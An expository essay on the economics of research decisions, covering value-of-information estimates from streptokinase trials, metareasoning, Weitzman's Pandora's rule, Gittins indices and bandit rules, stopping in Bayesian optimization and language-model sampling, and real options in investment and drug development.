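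Claxton, Griffin and colleagues (2015), in *How to estimate the health benefits of additional research*, traced how the value of research falls as evidence builds up. They used past trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in heart attack patients. They assumed 204,500 eligible patients a year in the UK and recalculated this value after successive trials.

| Latest trial reported | Probability that streptokinase reduces deaths | Deaths averted per year by using it | Deaths averted per year by removing all remaining uncertainty |
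|---|---|---|---|
| European 1 | 69% | 7,609 | 6,264 |
| NHLBI SMIT | 91% | 6,138 | 306 |
| European 3 | 98% | 7,125 | 27 |

Between the first two rows, the value of more research fell by 95%, although the probability of benefit rose only from 69% to 91%. It fell so far because a wrong choice had become less harmful as well as less likely. If streptokinase was the worse choice, using it would have caused about 20,000 extra deaths a year on the earlier evidence and about 3,400 on the later, calculated by dividing the expected loss by the chance of error.

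To compare research with other spending, Claxton and colleagues use an estimate that the National Health Service (NHS) spends £114,000 for each death it averts. At that rate, removing the uncertainty left after European 3 was worth at most £3 million for each year that the answer stayed useful. That might still have covered the cost of a modest trial. After a later trial, ISIS-2, reported, there was almost nothing to gain from further research.

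The streptokinase figures also show that deciding whether to use a treatment is separate from deciding whether to keep studying it. European 3 was the first point at which both a single trial and the pooled evidence favoured streptokinase on the usual test of statistical significance, which limits how often a useless drug appears to work. Claxton and colleagues estimate that, even before that trial reported, using the drug would have averted 5,696 deaths a year.

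Early adoption can make later research impossible. In 2001 Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence approved a class of drugs for Alzheimer's disease despite considerable uncertainty about their long-term effects. A large public trial studying those effects then failed to recruit enough patients because so many could already get the drugs.

All these figures rest on the assumption that doctors will do whatever the evidence favours. A further trial that is worthless on that assumption may still save lives by persuading doctors who had ignored earlier trials. Claxton and colleagues accept that trials can have this effect, but argue that guidelines or incentives may change practice at lower cost, without giving some patients the worse treatment.

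### Why few funders use the calculations

Minelli and Baio (2015) report in *Value of Information* that funders mostly set research priorities by expert consensus, with little formal assessment of value for money. Andronis reviewed the barriers to analytic methods and found that none of the methods had a formal place in setting priorities. *Value of Information Analysis Principles and Applications* attributes this to difficult calculations and a lack of awareness. In 2020, a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, tried to address both problems by publishing an introduction, *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, and a guide to computation, *Value of Information Analytical Methods*.

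Two pilots suggest that knowing how to do the calculation isn't enough. *A pilot study on the use of decision theory* (Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, 2004) worked through several topics for the NHS programme that commissions research on treatments. The work met the programme's deadlines, but each topic took about six weeks of a researcher's time. According to a later account by Claxton and Mark Sculpher, the committees found the results interesting and potentially useful but did not change any decision because of them.

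The other pilot took place at SWOG, a US network that runs cancer trials. Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, estimated the value of nine proposed trials and gave the results to the committee that decides which proposals go forward. The estimates ranged from −$2.1 billion to $16.5 billion. The committee's average score changed for eight of the nine proposals, but none moved between approval and rejection. The proposals with the highest and lowest estimated values ended with the same score, the worst of the nine.

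The committee had some reason for caution. Before subtracting the cost of obtaining it, evidence that a decision-maker is free to ignore cannot have negative value, so a negative estimate must include something else. Here that was mostly the price of the drugs. A successful trial would bring them into use, and they would cost more than the assumed value of their benefits. Investigators objected that they did not control drug prices and that using totals put trials in rare cancers at a disadvantage. Carlson and colleagues responded by adding estimates that left out treatment costs and estimates per patient. SWOG's clinical experts also found it hard to say how uncertain they were about a treatment, which the calculation depends on. At the end, 42% of the committee members surveyed supported adding the estimates to the review process and 17% opposed it.

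Carlson and colleagues conclude that the barriers are mainly cultural. That seems only partly right, since including drug prices can change an estimate by billions of dollars, which gives a committee good reason to ask what the estimate measures.

### Thinking as a way of gathering information

A decision-maker can also learn by thinking. Suppose the evidence on the treatment is already in a database and only the analysis is missing. If the analysis would give the right answer 80% of the time, it is worth 22, just as the trial was, and is worth doing if the computing time and delay cost less than that. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea for artificial intelligence around 1990 under the name rational metareasoning, meaning reasoning about how to reason. With $b$ for the current belief and $b'$ for the belief after a computation $c$, the value of doing that one computation and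 then acting is

$$E_{b'}\big[\max_a E[U(a)\mid b']\big] - \max_a E[U(a)\mid b] - \text{cost}(c).$$

The value of a computation is its expected value of sample information minus its cost. The full definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) also counts the benefits and costs of the best computations that could follow. When no computation has positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this rule to language models.

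Nicholas Hay and colleagues put the problem in a standard form in 2012. The agent's beliefs are the states, and at each step it either runs another computation or stops and takes the action that looks best. This makes thinking a stopping problem like those for a single project. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that finding the best sequence of computations is usually intractable, so Hay and colleagues looked only one computation ahead. Their programs still did better than programs that did not reason about their computations. But looking only one step ahead has the same weakness here as it does with trials. After one favourable analysis of the treatment, a second has no value by itself, so the agent stops, even if two more would be worth the effort.

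Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, and it has its own cost. Suppose an analysis is worth 22 and costs 20, and working out those two numbers costs 3. A team that works them out and then runs the analysis ends up 1 worse off than if it had done nothing, and 3 worse off than if it had run the analysis straight away. To know that in advance, the team would have to estimate the value of making the estimate, which also costs something, and so on without end.

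Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), argue that it is a mistake to look for the best deliberation before each decision. They start from perfect rationality, which requires the best action at every instant. No real agent can achieve this, because choosing takes time. A program can instead compute what would have been the best action when it started, but a chess program that did this might take $10^{50}$ times too long. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian object that choosing the best deliberation is often harder than the original problem, and that this choice takes time too.

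They propose bounded optimality, which applies to the agent's whole program. For a machine $M$, a set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of programs that it can run and an environment $E$, the best program is

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E),$$

where $V$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on that machine in that environment. All the time that the program spends thinking, including any time spent deciding whether to think, lowers $V$ through its effect on what the agent does. The regress ends because the program does not have to justify each step while it runs. It may estimate the value of some computations and follow a crude fixed rule for the rest, and it is optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine.

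Someone still has to find that program, and Russell and Subramanian construct provably optimal ones only for a simple class of machines, which they illustrate with automated mail sorting. For harder cases they define a weaker standard. A program meets it if running on a machine faster by some constant factor would let it match the best program on sufficiently hard problems.

Designing the program also takes effort, which is worthwhile only if the program will make many decisions. Russell and Subramanian note that for an agent built to make a single decision in a single situation, bounded optimality is the same as Good's proposal, so it does not avoid the regress. A research funder makes many similar decisions and can therefore choose a general policy and judge it by its results across the programme. Six weeks of analysis adds little to the cost of a trial worth millions of pounds but a lot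 to that of a small grant, so one reasonable policy would be to do the full calculation only for studies above a certain cost.

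## Choosing which line to pursue next

A laboratory with several untried ideas has to decide which to test first and when to settle for the best result so far. Weitzman (1979) solved one version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. His example is a research department looking for a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing.

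The department should develop omega first, even though alpha costs less, always saves something, and is worth more on its own (62.5 on average, against 28 for omega). If omega succeeds, the department can stop without paying for alpha, and if omega fails, alpha is still available. This plan is worth −20 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78. If the department starts with alpha, it will want to develop omega too, whatever alpha saves. Even if alpha saves 100, omega offers a 20% chance of saving 140 more, an average gain of 28 for a cost of 20. The department then always pays for both, and the plan is worth 75. Starting with omega is worth 3 more because it avoids alpha's cost of 15 one time in five.

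### The reservation price

Weitzman's solution gives each option a reservation price, the value already in hand at which paying to examine the option just breaks even. If an option costs $c$ to examine and turns out to be worth $X$, its reservation price $z$ solves

$$c = E[\max(X - z,\, 0)].$$

For alpha, $z$ is 70, because someone who already had 70 would have a 50% chance of gaining 30, which is worth the cost of 15. For omega, $z$ is 140, because a 20% chance of gaining 100 is worth the cost of 20. The rule is to examine the option with the highest reservation price next, and to stop once the best result in hand is at least as high as every remaining reservation price. Weitzman describes the options as closed boxes and calls this Pandora's rule.

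The rule requires only one calculation per option, and that calculation doesn't depend on the other options. The rule is optimal if the options are independent and the searcher knows their costs and probabilities, examines them one at a time, can return to earlier results, and must examine an option before using it. Funding several options at once is a portfolio problem.

*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) summarises a short proof that Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2016. One way to understand it is to imagine a backer who pays for every test and in return keeps any part of the adopted technology's value above its reservation price. The backer breaks even on average if the department adopts every technology that tests above its reservation price, and loses money if it sometimes rejects one. The backer can never expect a profit, so the department does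 at least as well with the backer as without.

With the backer, tests are free and each technology is worth its capped value, which is the lower of its actual value and its reservation price. That makes alpha worth 55 or 70 and omega worth 0 or 140. If the department always ended with the technology that had the higher capped value, it would get 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78 on average, so no plan can be worth more than 78, with or without a backer. Pandora's rule reaches that limit because it always accepts a result above the technology's own reservation price and always ends with the technology that has the higher capped value.

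### Why long shots come early

Outcomes below the reservation price don't affect the order in which to examine options, because the reason to examine an option now rather than later is the chance that it will end the search. If alpha's worse outcome were 0 instead of 55, alpha would be worth much less, but its reservation price would still be 70.

For a line that costs $c$ to test and pays $R$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, the reservation price is $R - c/p$. Suppose two lines each cost 10 to test. One has a 50% chance of paying 30 and the other a 10% chance of paying 150. Both are worth 5 on average after the cost of testing, but their reservation prices are 10 and 50, so the second line should be tested first. If all the lines have the same prize, the rule is to test the one with the highest probability of success per unit of cost. Weitzman notes that this is also the standard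 rule for finding a lost object.

The case for starting with a long shot depends on being able to continue afterwards. If the department could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha. Delay also affects the choice. In Weitzman's original version, alpha takes one period to develop, omega takes two, and the interest rate is 10% per period. Starting with omega is then only slightly better, at 56.3 against 55.9. At 12%, by the same formula, it is better to start with alpha. A funder in a hurry may therefore be right to prefer the safer and faster line.

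A common shortcut is to test whichever option offers the largest expected improvement on the best result so far, after subtracting its cost. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, give an example in which this shortcut picks the wrong option. The searcher has 10 in hand and two closed boxes that cost 1 each to open. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. The expected improvements after costs are 1 and 0.6, so the shortcut opens the first box. The reservation prices are 12 and 13, so Pandora's rule opens the second. Opening the second box first is worth 11.4, against 11.3 for the opposite order. The loss is only 0.1 here, but it can be arbitrarily large in other cases. The shortcut does give the right time to stop in Weitzman's problem, because Pandora's rule stops exactly when no single test is worth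 its cost.

Weitzman assumed that a test reveals everything at once, but later work extends the rule to options examined in stages. Suppose omega's development begins with a pilot that costs 8 and has a 40% chance of a promising result. Finishing the work after a promising pilot costs 12 and succeeds half the time, while an unpromising pilot means certain failure. The total cost of both stages and the overall chance of success are the same as before, but omega's reservation price rises from 140 to 176 because the department can save 12 by stopping after an unpromising pilot. After a promising pilot, the reservation price rises to 216.

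### Bandit problems

In Weitzman's problem, one test reveals what an option is worth. But when a chemist samples from several families of compounds, each test adds only a little evidence about how often that family works. Choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, where each trial yields both a payoff and information, is called a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". Herbert Robbins formulated it in 1952, with clinical trials as an application. It had a reputation for being insoluble. Scully and Terenin repeat an anecdote in which a well-known mathematician, asked to imagine that somebody had solved it, replied that it "is not of such a nature that it can be solved".

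John Gittins and David Jones presented a solution in 1972. They assumed that a payoff one trial later is worth a fraction $\delta$ as much, where $\delta$ is the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% chance that the whole programme ends after each trial. The Gittins index of an option is

$$G = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \delta^t r_t\right]}{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \delta^t\right]},$$

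where $r_t$ is the payoff from trial $t$ and $\tau$ ranges over all the rules for when to stop trying the option. The index is therefore the best average payoff per trial, with later trials counting for less, that the option can offer somebody free to give up on it. The optimal policy is always to try the option with the highest index. Weitzman's reservation price is a special case.

For example, an option might either succeed or fail on each trial, with every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. A single trial succeeds with probability 0.5. If the chemist keeps trying until the first failure, long runs happen mostly when the success rate is high, so with $\delta = 0.9$ the average payoff is 0.68 per trial. The best stopping rule raises this to 0.70, which is the option's index.

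Goodman (2009), in *Lecture 5*, derives the same number by comparing the option with a machine whose success rate $p$ is known. Start the counts at one success and one failure, to represent the uniform prior, and let $a$ and $b$ be the counts after some trials. The value of having both the option and the machine available is

$$V(a,b) = \max\left\{\frac{p}{1-\delta},\;\; \frac{a}{a+b}\big[1 + \delta V(a+1,b)\big] + \frac{b}{a+b}\,\delta V(a,b+1)\right\}.$$

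The first term is the value of using the known machine forever, and the second is the value of trying the uncertain option once more. The index is the $p$ at which the two are equal. Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, computed the index for many combinations of successes and failures. The table below shows some of their values, converted to a rate per trial, for options that all have an expected success rate of 0.5.

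| Results so far | Index at discount factor 0.5 | At 0.75 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 9 successes, 9 failures | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 99 successes, 99 failures | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The amount by which an index exceeds 0.5 is the value added by the option's uncertainty. This amount shrinks as results accumulate and grows with the chemist's patience, because a patient chemist has more time to use what the trials reveal.

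Suppose a doctor can choose between an untested treatment with an expected success rate of 50% and a treatment known to work 65% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the doctor should try the untested treatment first. If the first trial fails, the untested treatment's index falls to 0.50, and the doctor should switch to the known treatment for good. If it succeeds, the index rises to 0.80, and the doctor should continue with the new treatment. A doctor following the optimal policy can therefore abandon a treatment after a single failure, even though it may well be the better one.

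The theorem applies only when the options are independent, an option changes only when somebody tries it, and the discount factor is constant. With a fixed number of trials and no discounting, information becomes less useful as the end approaches, and the index policy is no longer optimal in general.

#### Upper-confidence rules and Thompson sampling

Gittins indices are laborious to compute for complicated options, and many people use simpler rules. An upper-confidence rule scores each option by its average result plus a margin for uncertainty, and tries the one with the highest score. In a well-known version that Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, the score of an option tried $n$ times out of $N$ trials in total is

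$$\bar{x} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is its average result, on a scale from 0 to 1. After 100 trials, an option that has succeeded in 40 of its 80 trials scores 0.84, and one that has succeeded in 8 of its 20 scores 1.08. The rule therefore tries the second, although it has done worse so far. Neither a prior nor a discount factor is necessary. As trials accumulate, the expected loss compared with always choosing the best option grows only with the logarithm of their number.

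Upper confidence bounds are closely related to the Gittins index. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that, for options with normally distributed results, the index approaches the $\delta$-quantile of the belief about the option's average as the discount factor $\delta$ approaches 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the index would be roughly the value that the average has a 1% chance of exceeding. The approximation is for patient decision-makers, whose discount factor is close to 1. In the success-or-failure example, the 0.9-quantile for an untried option is 0.9, well above its index of 0.70.

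Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses randomness instead of a margin. It draws one value at random from the current belief about each option and tries the option with the highest draw. In the example with the known 65% treatment, it tries the untested treatment with probability 0.35. That probability falls to 0.12 after one failure or rises to 0.58 after one success. Unlike the index policy, Thompson sampling never abandons the new treatment. It also works when options are correlated, because it can draw all the values together from a joint belief. Some AI research agents use bandit rules like these to choose their next experiment.

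These rules suit a doctor better than they suit most laboratories. Every patient's outcome matters, so a doctor has reason to keep using whatever seems to work best. A laboratory usually cares only about the best result it has at the end, and a poor result along the way does no harm beyond using up the resources for that test. A laboratory that wanted only to find the better of the two treatments would run no trials on the one whose success rate it already knows. A rule designed to get the best total results during the search puts most of its trials on the apparent leader, and may leave too few to tell whether a rival is better.

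### Where index rules fail

An index values each option in isolation, so it can lead to the wrong choice when options affect one another. Correlation is the most important case in research. Suppose a line costs 10 and pays 30 if a certain assumption holds, which has probability 0.4. A preliminary test costs 1, pays nothing and reveals whether the assumption holds. The test's reservation price is −1, so a researcher following Pandora's rule would never run it and would pursue the line directly, for an expected gain of 2. Running the test first, and pursuing the line only if the assumption holds, has an expected gain of −1 + 0.4 × 20 = 7.

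Weitzman expected it would be better to start with options that reveal a lot about the others, but saw no simple rule for doing so. Beyhaghi and Cai describe partial solutions for the version of the problem that minimises total cost. One generalises Weitzman's rule, and its cost is within a constant factor of the cost of the best plan that fixes the order in advance. Finding a plan close to the best fully flexible one can require an impractical amount of data.

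Switching costs cause a similar problem. If moving a team to another line costs money, the value of the move depends on how likely the team is to move back, which depends on how the other lines might turn out. No index computed from one line alone can account for this. A team should stay with its current line when another has only a slightly higher index.

Pandora's rule can also fail if results have value during the search. Weitzman suggested that the best first choice might then be a cheap, safe project that supplies modest benefits while the search continues. In *A More General Pandora Rule?*, Olszewski and Weber consider payoffs that depend on everything found, such as a student's benefit from courses taken while choosing a subject. They prove that, for a broad class of such payoffs, a natural generalisation of the rule is optimal for all costs and probabilities only if the problem is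 equivalent to one of Weitzman's. It is equivalent, for example, when each result brings a bonus that doesn't depend on the others, because the searcher can subtract the expected bonus from the cost of the test.

A laboratory can often adopt a method without testing it, which Weitzman's model rules out. Doval (2014), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, gives the example of a student choosing between two schools, each of which costs 0.25 to visit. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and school B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. If the student must visit a school before attending it, the best plan is to visit A first and stop if it is worth 5, for an expected gain of 2.56. If the student can accept a place unseen, the best plan is to visit B first, then accept A without a visit if B is worth 0, or visit A and take the better of the two if B is worth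 3. The expected gain is then 2.63.

Finding the best plan is computationally hard when there are many such options. But Beyhaghi and Cai report that a searcher who decides in advance which options to inspect before taking them can always get at least 80% of the best possible value.

Researchers also think of new lines as they work. Scully and Terenin note that the index policy can stop being optimal if options appear at arbitrary times. *Sequential Learning with Endogenous Consideration Sets* (Pavan and Fershtman, 2020) shows that an index policy can still be optimal when researchers choose whether to look for new options, because looking gets its own index. Suppose that looking costs 3 and is equally likely to find a technology like alpha or one like omega. The index of looking is then 110, because there is a 10% chance of finding an omega that succeeds, and 0.1 × (140 − 110) = 3. The department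 should test any omega it finds, ignore every alpha because its reservation price of 70 is below 110, and stop at the first success.

In this example, the department never returns to an alpha, because searching again is always better. Pavan and Fershtman prove that this holds if the prospects of finding new options stay the same or improve. If those prospects get worse, the department may go back to options it had set aside. A researcher who is running out of ideas therefore has good reason to reconsider old ones.

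### Stopping in Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding the best option when each test is expensive, such as the best recipe for a material or the best settings for training an AI model. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the result of each untried option and estimates how uncertain that prediction is, and the software uses both to choose the next test.

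Popular software often divides each setting's expected improvement by its cost and tests the setting with the highest ratio. In Weitzman's example, it would test alpha first, because alpha's ratio is 5.2 and omega's is 2.4. Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* that if all tests cost the same, the ratio leads to the same choices whether a test costs a fraction of a penny or a million pounds. It can also waste a budget on cheap tests that offer little improvement. They use Weitzman's reservation price instead. Similar settings tend to give similar results, so the options are correlated and his theorem doesn't apply. Their method therefore recomputes every reservation price after each result.

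In *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Xie, Cai and colleagues add the matching stopping rule. The software stops when no untried setting has an expected improvement greater than its cost. They measure a run by its total cost plus how far its best result falls short of the best possible one. They prove that, on average, a run using this rule does no worse on that measure than one that stops after its first test. The proof relies on the fact that every test before stopping has an expected improvement at least equal to its cost.

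The guarantee is weak, since a rule that always stopped after one test would also meet it. It does rule out spending heavily for nothing, which many existing stopping rules did in the experiments. But the rule can still stop too soon, because it looks only one test ahead and can miss tests that are worth their cost only in combination, as in Ross's problem of the object hidden in boxes.

Xie and colleagues compared seven stopping rules, including their own, on 35 datasets from a benchmark for tuning machine-learning models, at three costs of computing time. They paired each rule with several methods of choosing the next test. Depending on the cost, their rule was among the best three on 21 to 26 datasets when they chose tests by reservation price, and on 24 to 28 when they chose them by improvement per unit of cost. By chance, a rule would be among the best three on 15. Their rule came first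 on 20% to 40% of the datasets. On six datasets where they counted early stops, it stopped before the limit of 200 tests in 584 of 600 runs. But it frequently failed to stop in time when they paired it with Thompson sampling or a confidence-bound rule for choosing tests.

Simpler rules performed best on two of three image-recognition tasks in another benchmark. One such rule stops a run when the best result has not changed for five tests. The theoretical rule also needed practical adjustments. Xie and colleagues did not let any rule stop a run during the first 20 tests, because early estimates are unstable. In harder problems, they also averaged the stopping signal over 20 tests.

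The rule also requires somebody to put costs and results in the same units, for example by deciding that an extra percentage point of accuracy is worth 1,000 seconds of computing. A laboratory with a fixed budget may have no such exchange rate. Xie and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the options are independent and the budget only has to be met on average, the best policy is Pandora's rule with every cost multiplied by a suitable constant. A smaller budget requires a larger constant, which makes the search stop earlier.

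### Repeated sampling from a language model

A common way to get a better answer from a language model is to generate several answers, score them with a second model and keep the best. Users normally fix the number of answers in advance, which wastes computation on easy questions. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each answer as one of Weitzman's boxes. All the boxes are alike, so the only decision is when to stop. If the user knew how scores were distributed, the best rule would be to stop at the first answer whose score reached the reservation price, just as the laboratory repeats a trial until its best result is worth at least 80.

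In practice, nobody knows the distribution of scores for a new question. Kalayci and colleagues estimate it from the answers generated so far, compute an upper confidence bound on the reservation price, and stop when the best score exceeds that bound. The upper bound guards against stopping too soon after a few unusually poor answers. Because scores have different scales on different questions, the method converts each score into an estimated chance that a user would accept the answer, judged against an answer better than 99% of those the model would give to the same question.

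The tests covered 200 prompts, four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two scoring models, for a total of 1,600 combinations. In nearly all of them, the adaptive method matched or beat the best fixed number of answers once costs were counted, even though that number was chosen with hindsight. When both approaches used the same average number of answers, the adaptive method found the higher-scoring answer in more than 54% of comparisons at most cost levels, counting ties as half. This is a modest advantage, since equally good methods would each score 50%.

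The largest savings came from a variant in which the user sets a target quality and the software stops when it estimates that an answer has reached it. For targets of 75% estimated acceptance or higher, this variant needed 15% to 35% fewer answers than a fixed number that achieved the same quality, with the largest savings at the strictest targets. But it doesn't weigh the expected improvement from another answer against the resources needed to generate it, so the user still has to decide what level of quality justifies the extra answers. Quality here is also the scoring model's estimate, so the search will stop too soon if the model overrates a bad answer enough to meet the target.

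## The value of being able to abandon, delay or expand a project

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest in a project later, or to delay, expand or abandon it. Economists took the name from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Funding the pilot stage in Weitzman and colleagues' synthetic-fuel example gives the funder a similar right.

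Suppose a pilot costs 10 and full development costs 100. The finished project pays 250 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 20, and the pilot reveals which. A backer who commits to both stages in advance expects to lose 21:

$$-10 - 100 + 0.3 \times 250 + 0.7 \times 20 = -21.$$

A backer who can abandon the project after the pilot will develop it only if it is going to pay 250:

$$-10 + 0.3 \times (250 - 100) + 0.7 \times 0 = 35.$$

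The right to abandon is worth the difference, 56, because 70% of the time it avoids a loss of 80. That figure slightly overstates the option's value, since the backer could simply turn the project down, and compared with doing that the gain is 35. A value-of-information calculation also gives 35, because learning the payoff before paying for development is worth 0.3 × 150 = 45 and the pilot costs 10.

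The right to expand can change the decision to abandon. Suppose that completing the project, whatever it pays, also allows the backer to spend 60 on a second version. That version is equally likely to be worth 240 or nothing, and the backer will find out which before spending the 60. This right is worth 0.5 × (240 − 60) = 90. After a bad pilot, spending 100 on development now brings 20 + 90 = 110, so the backer should continue. The whole project is worth 69, and the right to abandon it after the pilot is worth nothing because the backer would never use it. *The Valuation of R&D Projects with an Option to Expand* (Brandão, Dyer and Fernandes, 2015) includes this effect in a model of drug development, where a company might later adapt a drug for adults to treat children.

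### When waiting is worth more than starting

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a firm that can build a factory for $800. The factory would make one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth $1,100 today, so building it now gains $300. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386.

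If the firm waits, it loses the first widget, worth $100, but saves $73 in interest on the building cost. It also avoids a 50% chance of owning a factory worth $250 less than it cost, and avoiding that risk is worth $114 today. The usual rule, to invest whenever a project is worth more than it costs, leaves out the value of the option to wait, which the firm gives up by investing. In this example, the firm should build immediately only if the factory costs less than $642.

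McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved a general version of the problem. The cost $I$ is fixed, the opportunity never expires, and the value $V$ of the finished project follows a random walk in percentage terms. Its volatility $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change. Let $r$ be the interest rate and $\delta$ the payout rate, which is the yearly income from a finished project as a share of its value. Waiting means giving up that income. The firm should invest when $V$ first reaches

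$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,I, \qquad \beta = \frac12 - \frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2}-\frac12\right)^2 + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}.$$

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck develop this approach in their 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*. Below the threshold, the opportunity is worth $F(V) = aV^\beta$ for some constant $a$. At the threshold, its value must equal the payoff from investing, $V^* - I$. The slope of $F$ must also be 1 there, because otherwise the firm could do better by investing slightly earlier or later. These two conditions determine $a$ and $V^*$.

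With an interest rate and payout rate of 4% each and a volatility of 20%, $\beta$ is 2, so the firm should invest only when the project is worth at least twice its cost. If the project is worth exactly its cost, investing now gains nothing, but the right to invest later is worth a quarter of the cost.

| Volatility | Threshold, as a multiple of cost, with a 4% payout rate | With an 8% payout rate |
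|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 2.76 | 1.78 |

The interest rate is 4% throughout the table. A higher payout rate makes waiting more expensive and brings the threshold closer to the usual rule.

Few research opportunities stay open forever, since a rival may finish first. McDonald and Siegel show that a constant risk of the project's value dropping to zero has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If the threshold for investing is otherwise twice the project's cost, a 10% yearly risk of this kind lowers it to 1.46 times the cost.

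The same formula applies to scrapping a project. With the original figures, the owner of a finished project should keep it until its value falls to half its scrap value, because scrapping gives up the chance of a recovery. This argument for waiting assumes that the project earns income in the meantime, but an unfinished line of research usually costs money.

### Uncertainty that only the work resolves

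Waiting is useful only if new information arrives while nobody is working on the project. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck 1992, published in final form in 1993) therefore separates technical uncertainty from input cost uncertainty. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material a project will need, and only doing the work resolves it. Input cost uncertainty is about outside prices and regulations, which change even when nobody is working.

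In Pindyck's example of technical uncertainty, a first phase costs $1 and has an even chance of finishing the project. If it doesn't, a second phase costs another $4. The finished project is worth $2.80, less than its expected cost of $3. But the firm can stop if the first phase doesn't finish the project, so starting has an expected gain of −$1 + 0.5 × $2.80 = $0.40, and the firm should start.

In his example of input cost uncertainty, a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next year, with equal probability. Investing now gains $0.20. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, gains an average of 0.5 × $1.20 = $0.60, ignoring interest, so the firm should wait.

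For purely technical uncertainty and a zero interest rate, Pindyck's model has an exact solution. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the total cost divided by its expected value, it is worth starting as long as the expected cost is below

$$K^* = V\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{1+s^2}\right).$$

When $s$ is 0.5, a firm should be willing to start a project expected to cost up to 20% more than it is worth. This limit on expected cost stays below twice the project's value, however large $s$ becomes.

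Projects often face both technical and input-cost uncertainty, and input-cost uncertainty can easily have the larger effect. Suppose a project is worth 10 when finished, interest is 5%, and the firm can spend at most 2 a year. If costs are certain, the firm should start only if the expected cost is at most 8.9. Technical uncertainty with $s$ at about 0.47 raises that limit to 10.7, while input costs that fluctuate by 20% a year lower it to 4.9. With both kinds of uncertainty, the limit is 5.9.

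Pindyck applied the model to American nuclear power plants at the end of 1982. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000 and had an average expected cost of $1,435, so the usual rule favoured building. But regulations were changing unpredictably. If this made expected costs fluctuate by 7% a year, the highest acceptable cost was between $1,251 and $1,293, depending on the technical uncertainty. If they fluctuated by 20% a year, it was below $900. Pindyck concludes that these figures seem to justify some utilities' decisions to cancel plants, although the model assumes a utility can stop and resume construction at no extra cost.

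He expects technical uncertainty to matter far more in research and development, which supports starting with a small commitment. But a laboratory whose main expense is computing time, for example, may have good reason to wait if the price is likely to fall.

### Valuing a drug project

*Patents and R&D as Real Options* (Schwartz, 2003) values a drug project whose cost and income are both uncertain. The company holds a twenty-year patent and expects to spend $100 million over ten years. The drug would earn an estimated $20 million a year if it were ready now. Estimates of income and remaining cost change during development, and each year the project has about a 7% chance of failing outright, for example because of a severe side effect.

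Schwartz simulated 100,000 possible histories of the project in quarterly steps. He worked backwards from the end of the patent, using regression to estimate what continuing was worth in each quarter, given the estimates of cost and income at that point. If continuing was worth less than the next quarter's spending, the company abandoned the project.

| Method of valuation | Value of the project |
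|---|---|
| One forecast, with no uncertainty about cost or income | −$7.4 million |
| Uncertain cost and income, with no right to abandon | $5.2 million |
| Uncertain cost and income, with the right to abandon | $13.4 million |

The right to abandon is worth $8.2 million, more than half of the project's total value. The company abandoned the project in 41% of the simulated histories, mostly in the first two years. The actual share would be somewhat smaller, because the simulation uses probabilities adjusted for risk. The improvement from −$7.4 million to $5.2 million comes from uncertainty about cost, not from abandonment. A fall in cost adds more to the project's value than an equal rise takes away, so this uncertainty raises the average value.

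The model also produces a stopping rule that a company could apply. With the other figure unchanged, the project is not worth starting if its expected cost is above $125 million or its estimated income is below $13.6 million a year. When income is more uncertain, the company abandons the project more often and the right to abandon is more valuable. More uncertainty about cost has the opposite effect on how often it abandons because, as in Pindyck's model, only further work can reveal the cost.

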